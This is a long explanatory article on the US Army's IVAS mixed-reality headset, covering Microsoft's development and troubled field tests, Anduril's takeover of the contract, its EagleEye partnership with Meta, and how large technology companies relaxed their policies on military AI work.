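# Anduril, Meta and the US Army's IVAS and EagleEye headsets

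## Microsoft's Army headset and its test results, 2018 to 2024

Microsoft began developing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a mixed-reality headset for US Army infantry, in 2018. The headset placed computer images in the wearer's view of the real surroundings and combined night vision, maps, a compass and the picture from a rifle's sight in one display. The Army planned to buy about 121,500 sets. It received almost 10,000 and put them in storage, after soldiers in the main test hit fewer targets with IVAS than with their usual equipment and most reported physical symptoms.

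Anduril, a defense technology company co-founded by Palmer Luckey, took over Microsoft's contract in 2025. The Army then ended IVAS, and Anduril is now competing to build the successor, using hardware it made with Meta, which pushed Luckey out in 2017. Any successor has to solve the problems with Microsoft's headset, most of which testers found early.

### What the Army wanted and what Microsoft built

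At night, an infantry soldier normally wears a night vision goggle on the helmet and carries a map on a phone-like device on the chest. To read the map, the soldier has to look down and light up a screen. The Army wanted one heads-up display that soldiers could read without looking down. Bloomberg News' *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018) quotes a government description of the aim, which was for soldiers to "detect, decide and engage before the enemy". Squads would also use the headset to train, fighting virtual enemies in real rooms.

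Fleishman (2018) reported in *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* that the Army wanted the head-mounted gear and body pack together to weigh no more than four pounds, and ideally just over two. The night vision would ideally detect a human-sized object 150 meters away with 90% accuracy by starlight alone. Software was to suggest routes, spot tripwires and warn of GPS jamming.

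The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on whether new systems work when soldiers use them. Its fiscal 2025 entry, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, describes each soldier's set as a display, a body-worn computer called a puck, a data radio and three batteries shaped to fit the body. The display carried thermal and low-light sensors, and the radio passed data among the soldiers of a company. A separate short-range wireless link sent the picture from the rifle's thermal sight to the display, so a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the sight or switching on an infrared aiming laser that an enemy with night vision could see.

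### Displays, night vision and nausea

Microsoft based the Army headset on its commercial HoloLens 2, which has a see-through display. A small projector sends light into a waveguide, a thin transparent plate in front of the eye. The light bounces along inside the plate until fine gratings direct it toward the eye. The wearer sees the surroundings directly through the plate, with no delay, even if the power fails. But a waveguide can only add light to the scene, so images wash out in bright sun. Some of the light also escapes forward, away from the wearer. The alternative is passthrough, in which cameras film the surroundings and an opaque screen shows them. Passthrough gives the designer control over the whole picture, but any fault or delay affects everything the wearer sees.

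The difference is smaller in darkness. A soldier wearing IVAS at night could see little through the clear glass and depended on the camera picture much as a passthrough user does.

IVAS also replaced the image-intensifier tubes of traditional night-vision goggles with digital night vision. A tube turns faint light into electrons, multiplies them and fires them at a phosphor screen. It works in very little light with almost no delay. The Army's newest tube goggle, the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular, shows a white picture instead of the older green one, according to NTSA's *The 24 Programs the Army Promised to Expedite* (2023). Digital night vision uses an electronic sensor, a processor and a screen. A computer can label, record or share the image and merge it with a map, but each step takes time and power, and the sensors have struggled to match tubes in the darkest conditions. Thermal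 sensors, which detect heat, can supplement either kind.

A display's field of view is the angle of the scene it covers. A standard tube goggle covers about 40 degrees. The first IVAS versions covered 70, but spreading a fixed number of pixels over a wider angle leaves fewer per degree, so a distant figure looks coarser. Even with a wide display, a bulky housing can block the wearer's peripheral vision.

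Nausea most likely comes from a conflict between the senses, as seasickness does. When the head turns, the inner ear registers the motion at once, but the processed image arrives a moment late. If a soldier's head turns at 100 degrees per second and the picture lags by 50 milliseconds, the image is 5 degrees out of place, and a marker drawn on a person 100 meters away appears almost 9 meters to one side. Eyestrain occurs because the eyes turn inward for an object at one distance while the display's optics make them focus at another. Weight on the front of a helmet strains the neck. DOT&E has published the symptoms that soldiers reported with IVAS but no breakdown of their causes, so nobody outside the program can say how much each factor contributed.

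### Two agreements and the price of a headset

Microsoft won two awards, which published accounts often merge. The Army signed the first, a $480 million prototype agreement for about 2,500 headsets, on 20 November 2018 and announced it eight days later. The second, dated 26 March 2021, was a production agreement worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) assigns the larger sum to the 2018 award, as does Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*.

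Both were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. *Built for Speed* (Etemadi and Kamp, 2022) explains that a successful prototype allowed the Army to go straight to production with the same company, without a new competition. It counts $672 million in Army commitments to Microsoft for IVAS through 2021, before any spending on production. Some Microsoft employees protested against the work in 2019, but the company continued.

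The Army told Roque, in *US Army awards Microsoft USD21.9 billion IVAS contract*, that the production deal had a five-year base period and a five-year option. Dividing the $21.88 billion ceiling by 120,000 sets gives roughly $182,000 per set. This is an upper bound, because the ceiling also covers spare parts, support services and possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. The Army's early plan was to buy more than 44,000 systems at a little over $20,000 each. In its 2025 budget request, the Army asked for $255 million to buy 3,162 version 1.2 displays, or about $80,600 each, about four times the early figure.

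### Early warnings, 2019 to 2021

The Army organized development around "Soldier Touch Points", field tests after which Microsoft revised the design. The second, at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in late 2019, used HoloLens 2 headsets with added military sensors. DOT&E reported mixed results in its entry for fiscal 2020. In daylight, soldiers moved faster along planned routes because they no longer had to stop and work out where they were. A platoon-sized group of 49 kept formation better and spotted opposing forces that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Regular soldiers and marines generally liked the device. Special Forces soldiers and Rangers, who had better equipment to compare it with, saw little improvement in most functions.

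The night results were worse. Soldiers could pick out a person in the open under a bright moon, but less well as the moonlight faded, far short of the 2018 goal of seeing by starlight. Delay in the thermal image made it hard to move, and firing a rifle sometimes made the screen go blank or freeze. Testers found IVAS least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy, which are conditions an infantry night vision device is meant for. They also recommended reducing the light from the display.

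In December 2020, after a third test, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved the move toward production and authorized up to 10,000 sets, on condition that the Army fix the problems found and verify the fixes. Congress cut $235 million from the 2021 procurement budget. Appropriators objected that the Army was preparing a large purchase before any operational test of production-standard headsets.

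A fourth test, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in April 2021, included a 48-hour company mission. DOT&E withheld the performance results from its public entry that year but disclosed that the Army still had no plan for charging batteries during a 72-hour mission. In October 2021 the Army postponed the program by a year. Federal News Network's *Army adjusting expectations for first IVAS release* (2022) reports that Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, who had tried the headset, named image resolution as a difficulty. According to Stars and Stripes (January 2022), DOT&E found in a non-public assessment that IVAS had not yet shown that it could "serve as a fighting goggle".

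### The audit: how much approval is enough?

The general in charge of the program said in 2019 that the number one factor in judging IVAS was "do soldiers love it?" For the *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (April 2022), the DoD Inspector General reviewed 56 survey questions from the fourth test and interviewed program officials. The audit found that the Army had repeatedly asked soldiers for their opinions and used the answers to change the design, but had never decided what level of approval would justify buying the headset or what level would be low enough to stop. Army policy did not require it to set these levels. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

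The Army's acquisition chief rejected much of this. He replied that the $21.88 billion was a ceiling that included possible foreign sales, not a planned expense. He said soldiers' opinions varied with fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment, and that soldiers had at first disliked night vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. He thought the Army should use soldiers' acceptance to guide design choices, not to decide whether to produce the headset.

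He was right that the figure of up to $21.88 billion was never a forecast, but the auditors had the better argument on the main point. They asked only that each program set its own threshold in advance, not that the Army adopt a single pass mark. The historical examples show that a low score can be misleading, which is a reason to choose the threshold carefully. Without one, the Army could read any survey result as a reason to continue. The two sides had not settled the matter when the audit was published, and the program's largest test began the following month.

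### The main test, May and June 2022

At Fort Bragg, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of gear on three live-fire ranges, shooting individually, in pairs and as squads, by day and by night. The test is the strongest evidence available on whether the headset helped, because it compared the same tasks with and without IVAS.

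DOT&E reported in its entry for fiscal 2022 that the company of soldiers accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with IVAS. Soldiers also hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS on the range where they maneuvered in pairs. DOT&E gave no hit rates, and its public account does not include results from the other two ranges, so the size of the gap is unknown.

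A majority of soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort did so in under three hours, according to a summary of the restricted test report that Stars and Stripes (2022) published in October. Together, these figures imply that more than 40% of all the soldiers had symptoms within three hours, on missions lasting 72 hours. Some coverage has treated the 80% as a share of all soldiers rather than of those who felt discomfort.

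Soldiers also complained of poor vision in low light, difficulty telling friend from foe, bulk and limited peripheral vision. They preferred their existing map device and tube goggles. In leaked comments reported by The Independent, one soldier said the devices "would have gotten us killed", because the display's glow was visible from hundreds of meters away. Testers had reported the same problem in 2019.

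As in 2019, soldiers and leaders said the headset improved navigation and the coordination of unit movements. Failures that shut down the whole system had become less frequent, but failures of individual essential functions had not. Nickolas Guertin, then the director of DOT&E, recommended fixing the faults before wide deployment and did not call for cancellation. DOT&E later said in its fiscal 2023 entry that it could not determine the operational effectiveness of IVAS 1.0 because it was not representative of the final version the Army would produce.

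Microsoft had not received the report. It said its work with the Army had let it build and modify the device quickly, and that it was going ahead with deliveries. Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, said the term "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but he promised significant improvements in comfort and fit. Brigadier General Christopher Schneider said the program had met most of the Army's evaluation criteria.

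### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

In August 2022, after the test but before DOT&E's full report, Bush cleared the Army to start accepting the first 5,000 headsets. The Army redirected these version 1.0 headsets to training units. In December it ordered 5,000 of version 1.1, which had more reliable software and a better low-light sensor. *IVAS' Campaign of Learning Ensures Development, Production and Fielding Remain on Track* (Shear, 2023), the Army's own account, reports that the new sensor performed comparably to the PVS-14, an older single-tube goggle. That was a modest standard for a device meant to surpass existing night vision. Version 1.1 never had an operational test.

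The larger redesign was version 1.2, which the Army ordered from Microsoft on 20 December 2022. The new shape was meant to address "physiological impacts identified during testing", according to the U.S. Army's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System 1.2 development task order awarded* (2023). Microsoft replaced the helmet-like display with a flat, hinged one that soldiers could flip up, and narrowed the field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. A counterweight moved the balance back from the front of the head, and new software was meant to use less power.

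Soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tried the prototype for five days in January 2024 at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey. In August, two infantry squads used it at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, to check whether it worked with their weapons, its sensors met requirements and the network could support robots. DOT&E observed parts of the August trial but drew no conclusions about combat use because none of the year's events took place in realistic operational conditions.

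Judgments of version 1.2 therefore rest on less evidence than those of 1.0, and they conflict. An Army spokesperson, Ellen Lovett, told Task & Purpose in 2026 that the more than 400 prototypes had sufficiently improved low-light performance and reliability, with minor improvements in shape, but cost too much to produce in large numbers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concluded in its 2026 assessment of weapon programs that 1.2 had not adequately fixed either low-light vision or the weight on the helmet, and that users found it less useful than their older equipment. GAO also called the almost 10,000 sets of versions 1.0 and 1.1 obsolete, because soldiers had found them difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment. The Army could not update or reuse their components because the design did not allow parts to be swapped. The program had cost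 about $1.8 billion by then, or around $180,000 for each of those sets, including development.

The Army planned an operational assessment of version 1.2 for April 2025, which could have tested the conflicting claims from the Army and GAO. The Army canceled the assessment that month, when it approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril.

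## Anduril's takeover and Luckey's return to Meta, 2017 to August 2025

Palmer Luckey was a teenager when he created the Oculus headset, which started the consumer virtual-reality industry. Facebook (now Meta) bought his company in 2014. Mathews (2024), in *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare*, gives the price as $2 billion, and other reports go as high as $3 billion. Facebook dismissed Luckey in 2017, and he founded Anduril the same year. His quarrel with the company kept him away from headset technology that he had partly invented. Its end in 2024 allowed Anduril's bid for the Army's next headset to take the form it did.

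### Why Facebook dismissed Luckey

In September 2016 the Daily Beast revealed that Luckey had given $10,000 to Nimble America, a group that campaigned for Donald Trump with internet memes. According to UploadVR's *Palmer Luckey's Anduril Partners With Meta To Build Military XR Devices*, the group had by then put up a single billboard against Hillary Clinton, but many outlets wrongly reported that Luckey was paying for racist memes and online trolls. Facebook employees objected. Luckey apologized for the effect on Oculus and said he supported the Libertarian candidate, Gary Johnson. He left Facebook at the end of March 2017. The company said he would be "dearly missed" and, according to UploadVR, declined to say that it had fired him.

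Facebook said politics played no part in Luckey's firing. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Mark Zuckerberg about it at a hearing in April 2018, Zuckerberg declined to discuss a personnel matter but said, "I can commit that it was not because of a political view," according to the transcript TIME published.

That November the Wall Street Journal reported on internal emails from the weeks after the donation became public. According to Quartz's summary, the emails indicated that Zuckerberg had drafted Luckey's apology himself. The Journal found that Facebook had pressed Luckey to hide his support for Trump and endorse Johnson. Facebook replied that any mention of politics had been up to Luckey and that it had not pressured him to say anything untrue. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), the Journal also reported that a lawyer for Luckey had accused Facebook of illegally punishing his political activity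 and had negotiated an exit package of at least $100 million.

In 2018 Luckey would say only that leaving Facebook "wasn't my choice". By 2024, Business Insider reported, he was calling the company's denial of a political motive "absolutely insane" and saying that "reams of internal communications" contradicted it.

The emails and the size of the settlement make it hard to believe that politics played no part. Still, firing an executive because a donation caused an uproar is slightly different from firing him for his opinions, and Zuckerberg may have relied on that difference in his carefully worded sentence. Facebook never publicly gave another reason.

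Relations between Luckey and Meta improved in 2024. Zuckerberg told Tablet magazine that he had "a huge amount of respect" for Luckey, had been sad to see him go and hoped they could work together. About a month later he invited Luckey to try Orion, Meta's prototype augmented-reality glasses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had argued publicly with Luckey in April over the reasons for the firing, but apologized in October. UploadVR's *Meta CTO Publicly Apologizes To Palmer Luckey As Zuckerberg Praises Him* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that he had looked into the events and found he "was misinformed". Bosworth had not worked with Oculus at the time, and he noted that the people then in charge had left the company.

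Bosworth did not specify which of his claims had been wrong, and neither he nor Zuckerberg withdrew the 2018 testimony. Luckey said that Zuckerberg had also apologized and that all eight people who "orchestrated my ouster" were gone (Mathews, 2025, *Palmer Luckey and Mark Zuckerberg ended their bitter feud*). Zuckerberg's statement to Tablet contains no apology, so the claim that he apologized rests on Luckey's word.

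### Lattice and its addition to IVAS

Luckey started Anduril with Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens and Matt Grimm. A draft of their first pitch to investors included a soldier's headset called EagleEye, but the investors, who knew Luckey from Oculus, talked him out of it. According to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025), he later conceded that they had been right and that he had been too focused on proving wrong the people who fired him. Anduril turned to software, border surveillance towers and drones. Luckey said in 2025, in *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, that Anduril had no more than about a dozen employees when the Army was setting up IVAS.

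The software, called Lattice, merges data from many sensors and machines into one picture and assigns tasks to those machines. Anduril, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says Lattice uses sensor fusion, computer vision and machine learning to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest" near an operator. For example, a radar on a tower might pick up something moving while a drone's camera sees an object in the same place. Fusion software compares the two reports and, if position and movement agree, treats them as one object, labels it (as a small drone, say) and keeps updating its location. An operator can then send another machine to follow it. Lattice accepts data from other manufacturers' equipment as well as Anduril's own.

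In September 2024 Anduril announced that it had connected Lattice to Microsoft's headset. In a release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril Collaborates with Microsoft to Bring Lattice to the US Army's IVAS* (2024), the company called this an "initial integration" that let soldiers see threats in real time. A soldier could now see a marker for an object that a distant sensor had found, even with a building in the way.

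The Army had tried a headset before, in a program called Nett Warrior, and had given it up for a smartphone more than a decade earlier. Luckey told Mathews that such devices disappointed because the data they received, such as flat maps, was not useful enough. His explanation fits only part of the IVAS record. Better data could improve navigation and coordination, which soldiers in the 2022 test already liked, but it could not cure their nausea or improve their night vision. Lattice might help with one other complaint, the difficulty of telling friend from foe, provided that friendly units keep transmitting their positions and the headset draws the markers in the right place.

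### The transfer of the contract

On 11 February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take over IVAS, subject to the Defense Department's approval. Anduril would control production, delivery schedules and all further development of hardware and software, according to the joint release from Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would hand over responsibility for the contract along with "hardware, intellectual property, facilities, equipment, and personnel", in the companies' words as quoted by Munoz in *Anduril takes over as IVAS prime contractor*. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, became Anduril's preferred large-scale cloud for IVAS and for Anduril's own AI work, so Microsoft gained a continuing customer as it gave up a troubled product.

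Microsoft had stopped making the HoloLens 2, the commercial headset IVAS was based on, in late 2024. TechSpot reported that Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that it was ending headset hardware development to focus on cloud and AI. Bort wrote that the Army "stripped" Microsoft of the program, but the official account, from DOT&E, is that Microsoft asked the Army for the transfer.

Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft through a novation, in which one party to a contract replaces another with the customer's consent. Microsoft remained responsible until the Army consented. The Army signed on 10 April, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril gets green light from Army to take over Microsoft’s IVAS project*, and Anduril became the prime contractor on the existing terms.

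The Army was already seeking a successor to the headset, then called IVAS Next. In January it had asked firms what they could offer, including the display, the body-worn computer, night vision and a communications network for a company of soldiers. It held an online briefing for prospective bidders on the same day as the Microsoft and Anduril announcement, as DefenseScoop's *Microsoft plans to hand over reins of Army’s IVAS program to Anduril* noted. In March it renamed the successor Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) and said it expected a full and open competition.

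In March, Lieutenant General Robert Collins, the Army's top uniformed acquisition official, still said that "we are committed to IVAS", though he added that the Army was not then planning to buy version 1.2 in quantity. By April, the month of the novation, the Army had no plan to buy any. That month it canceled the operational assessment of version 1.2, stopped testing and production, and dropped the fielding scheduled to begin in the last quarter of 2025. It also issued its request for proposed solutions for SBMC.

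### What Anduril gained

The $22 billion in the headlines of Axios' *Anduril is taking over Microsoft's $22 billion IVAS project* (2025) and Tripathy's Reuters report, *Anduril takes over Microsoft's $22 billion US Army headset program*, is the contract's ceiling. The Army placed no orders for headsets after April. Tom Keane, Anduril's senior vice president of engineering, told Breaking Defense that Microsoft had already filled every production order, including one for 400 sets of version 1.2. So Anduril had no new hardware to deliver and was responsible for the software on headsets the Army already owned.

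Keane did say that Anduril had sped up software updates, which used to take about 180 days to get from a developer to a soldier and now took about 18 hours. Quick updates matter when soldiers are finding faults week by week, but the figure is Anduril's own and measures only how fast software arrives.

Anduril took over IVAS knowing that the production contract might yield little. In February, Breaking Defense's *Microsoft announces plan to slide $22 billion IVAS contract over to Anduril* explained that the company could end up with a small production run of somebody else's design, or with a canceled deal. In return, it would get more time working with Army leaders and access to both production and research funding, as Luckey confirmed. It also got Microsoft's engineers, who knew in detail what had gone wrong.

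An unnamed industry source objected that this was unfair to other bidders for the successor. The source argued that Anduril should spend its own capital, and that if it used the old contract to collect Army subsidies, it would be repeating the habits of the traditional defense contractors it criticizes. Luckey did not deny the advantage, but answered that some company was always going to be the incumbent and that rivals with better products could still get in.

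The Army's decision in April removed the largest part of the supposed subsidy, since there was no production money to collect. Anduril still had the access and the inherited knowledge, which are harder to value. The joint release gave no price for the transfer, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anduril paid for them.

### The agreement with Meta

Anduril announced on 29 May 2025 that it and Meta would "design, build, and field" a range of mixed-reality products for the military. The first was EagleEye, a helmet with a built-in display. Its name came from the 2017 pitch. The two companies had already submitted a joint white paper for SBMC.

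Anduril's release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), describes in general terms what each company would contribute. Anduril would supply Lattice, so that soldiers could see its picture of the battlefield and control drones and other machines through the headset. Meta would supply components and technology that Reality Labs, its headset division, first developed for consumers. The release also mentions Llama, Meta's family of AI models, which Meta had opened to national security users in November 2024. Bort reported that the devices would run Llama, but the release says only that the partnership builds on Meta's work supporting government use of the models.

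The companies also did not specify which optics they would share. Luckey singled out Meta's multibillion-dollar investment in lenses made of silicon carbide, a crystal that bends light more strongly than glass. In the Orion prototype, these lenses gave a 70-degree diagonal field of view in a device close to ordinary glasses. The first IVAS displays had the same field of view but a bulky housing. Meta had said, however, that Orion would have to sell for more than $10,000. An army might pay that price even if consumers would not, and UploadVR pointed out that military orders could build up the supply chain and eventually make the lenses cheap enough for Meta's own glasses.

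The licensing terms support that reading. Luckey explained them at a conference in 2025, in remarks collected in Road to VR's *What We Know So Far About Anduril’s ‘Eagle Eye’ Military XR Headset*. Anduril sells the military what the companies develop together, and Meta can use the same technology in consumer products. Anduril could also use everything Luckey's team had invented before the sale of Oculus and made at Facebook, along with whatever Meta had developed since.

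The companies said that private capital had funded the effort "without taxpayer support" and that reusing commercial parts would save the military billions of dollars. They did not publish a budget or say how they split the funding. The funding claim covers the joint products but not Anduril's separate work on IVAS, which came with a government contract. In the same release, the companies cited progress on that contract as part of the case for the team. They also said that IVAS headsets with Lattice "are in testing now", although the Army had stopped testing IVAS 1.2 a month earlier. Anduril may have meant trials of its software.

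Zuckerberg presented the agreement as national service, saying that Meta had spent a decade on AI and augmented reality and was proud to help bring them to those who "protect our interests at home and abroad". Luckey said that he and Zuckerberg had got back in touch after the Tablet article and talked about people dying needlessly because of barriers between the technology industry and the national security community. Mathews also saw a commercial motive, because the partnership put Meta in a better position to sell AI to the Pentagon, which had spent $156 billion on contracts in the first seven months of the fiscal year.

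Luckey also said that the work with Meta had been going on for almost a year, so it must have begun around September 2024, when Anduril was announcing its collaboration with Microsoft. It was well under way when Anduril took over Microsoft's contract. In 2024 an Anduril spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the "combined strengths of Anduril and Microsoft" could meet the Army's needs for IVAS Next. By May 2025, Meta had replaced Microsoft as the headset partner.

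The Army had opened SBMC to all bidders, so the rules did not require Meta to go through Anduril to reach the military headset market, although Bort concluded that it had to. The Army intended to award up to two prototype contracts, according to Defense Daily's *Army Rebrands IVAS Next, Plans Open Competition For Prototyping Period*. It planned hardware demonstrations in late May, a request for prototype proposals in mid-June and awards in late August 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Award Prototype Deals For IVAS Follow-On Effort*.

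## How large technology companies returned to military work, 2018 to 2026

Meta agreed to build military headsets with Anduril in May 2025, seven years after staff protests pushed Google out of a Pentagon AI project. Between those events, both Meta and Google relaxed their rules on military use. Microsoft had supplied the Pentagon for four decades and kept doing so, although some of its employees demanded that it cancel IVAS.

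### Project Maven and the letter against IVAS

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for it in September 2017, as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Journalists revealed the contract the following March. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. Nearly a dozen resigned, The Intercept (2018) reported, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

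Six days later Google published a set of AI principles. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that under them Google would not support "the use of AI for weaponized systems". The principles ruled out weapons and other technology built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury", along with surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. People could still argue over whether the principles ruled out even Maven, since software that labels objects in a video is not a weapon but can help someone choose a target.

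Microsoft took the opposite position in October 2018, the month before the IVAS award. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), its president, Brad Smith, promised the armed forces "the best technology that we create". Employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another one.

In February 2019 a group of employees wrote to Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella. They asked Microsoft to cancel the IVAS contract, stop developing any weapons technology and make that a public policy, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army* reproduces the letter. The signers argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development". They also said Smith's offer of a transfer did not help, because many engineers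 had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it was for surgeons, architects and games. By the time these engineers learned of the military use, their work was already in the product.

The letter had about 50 signatures at first and more than 250 within days, out of a workforce of around 130,000. Nadella answered on 25 February in an interview with CNN (2019). He said Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", and that the decision did not depend on whether 50, 100 or even 100,000 people in a company objected. Google had faced about 16 times as many protesters, over a contract that was due to expire anyway. Microsoft had just won its contract, and its leaders had already committed themselves in public.

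### What Meta and Google changed

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. On 4 November 2024 the company made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. It also made the models available to similar users in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, NDTV reported, and kept the ban for everyone else.

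Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception and listed Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the partners (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). Some of his examples were clerical, such as summarizing aircraft maintenance documents. Others were closer to combat. Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also opened its technology to US intelligence and defense agencies around this time, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

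Google's change followed on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a post by two senior executives, Manyika and Hassabis (2025). They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". They replaced the 2018 principles with three broad tenets but did not mention that the pledge on weapons was gone. Google now promises to stay consistent with international law and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", a test that a weapons project excluded by the old rule can pass.

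The third event came on 13 June 2025, when the Army swore in Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer and the executive responsible for its headsets, as a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. He joined Detachment 201, a new unit of part-time advisers, with Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) presents the appointments as a way for technology professionals to serve "without leaving their careers". Meta's policy did not change that day.

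By spring 2026 Google had gone further than its new principles required by agreeing to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, but Meta is not listed among them.

### Why the companies changed

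Clegg's stated reason was competition with China. He expected the world to settle on one open-source standard for AI, as it had with Linux, and wanted that standard to be American. The standard would also be Meta's, and *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) treated commercial competition as at least an equal motive. Rivalry with China already existed in 2018, when Google made its pledge, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. AI models had become far more useful since then, both to armies and to other users.

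Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably made military work more respectable among engineers, but there is little direct evidence of this. Neither Clegg nor Google's executives mentioned the war, and Meta changed its policy more than two and a half years after the invasion began.

Donald Trump's election victory cannot have caused Meta's first steps into military work. Meta opened Llama to military use the day before the vote, and Luckey says work on the joint headset began around September. The company may have been preparing for either result. Trump's victory is a more plausible explanation for Google's change, since Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons 15 days after the inauguration, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

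The financial incentives differed from case to case. Google was selling a service, and government cloud contracts had attracted it to Maven. Meta let developers use Llama for free, so it stood to gain influence more than licence fees. The best-supported explanation for Meta's work on the headset is that it had already spent heavily on displays that consumers were not yet buying in large numbers. Its agreement with Anduril reuses consumer parts and lets Meta put the results into its own products, so a military customer offered a second market for work Meta would have done anyway.

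Some employees still objected to military work, but they had lost much of their power to resist it. Nearly 600 people at Google signed a letter against the 2026 agreement when news of it leaked, later rising to about 1,000, a quarter of the number who had signed against Maven. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize.

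Meta also eliminated about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026 and reassigned another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). That May, employees used a petition and flyers in several US offices to protest against software that recorded their work, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). There is no sign of an organized protest against the headset. The 2026 cuts came too late to explain Meta's decision to enter military work, though they may help explain why so few people there have challenged it openly.

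### Conflicts of interest and democratic control

Bosworth joined the Army Reserve two weeks after Meta and Anduril announced their partnership. By then, the companies had submitted a joint paper for the Army's next headset. A caption in the U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* lists "virtual and augmented reality" among his areas of expertise. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that Detachment 201 would work on "broader conceptual things like talent management".

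When three more executives joined the Army's Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026, the Army credited the first four with influencing munitions supply analysis, investment in its own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (U.S. Army, 2026) does not mention the headset, and no public evidence shows that Bosworth advised on it. Still, Meta's partner Anduril builds autonomous systems, and an adviser who learns what the Army wants next can help an employer without intending to. The Army says the most useful experts are those still working in industry, which is true but also makes the conflict of interest hard to remove.

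Luckey's position raises the same problem more directly, because his company is competing for the headset contract. By October 2026 he was co-leading the newly formed Project Meridian (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). Jairaj (2026), in *Hegseth hands Pentagon's future to Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey*, accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of creating "a massive conflict of interest" by giving Musk and Luckey such a role.

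The best argument for working with the military is that voters should decide, through their government, how a democracy defends itself. Smith pointed out that the executive branch, Congress and the courts control the US armed forces. On this view, a few engineers or executives who deny soldiers a technology are overruling voters. Smith added that a company that leaves the market loses its chance to influence the rules. A commentary in War on the Rocks also accused Google of inconsistency for withdrawing from a Pentagon intelligence project while its ethics code did not rule out non-weapons work for other governments, including China's.

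Critics reply that the law has not kept pace with the technology. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans without breaking any statute. A promise to allow only lawful uses would not prevent this. Suppliers also cannot see what happens on a classified network. Google's agreement includes a statement that its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts found nothing in it that binds the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that "Google affirms it can't veto usage". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

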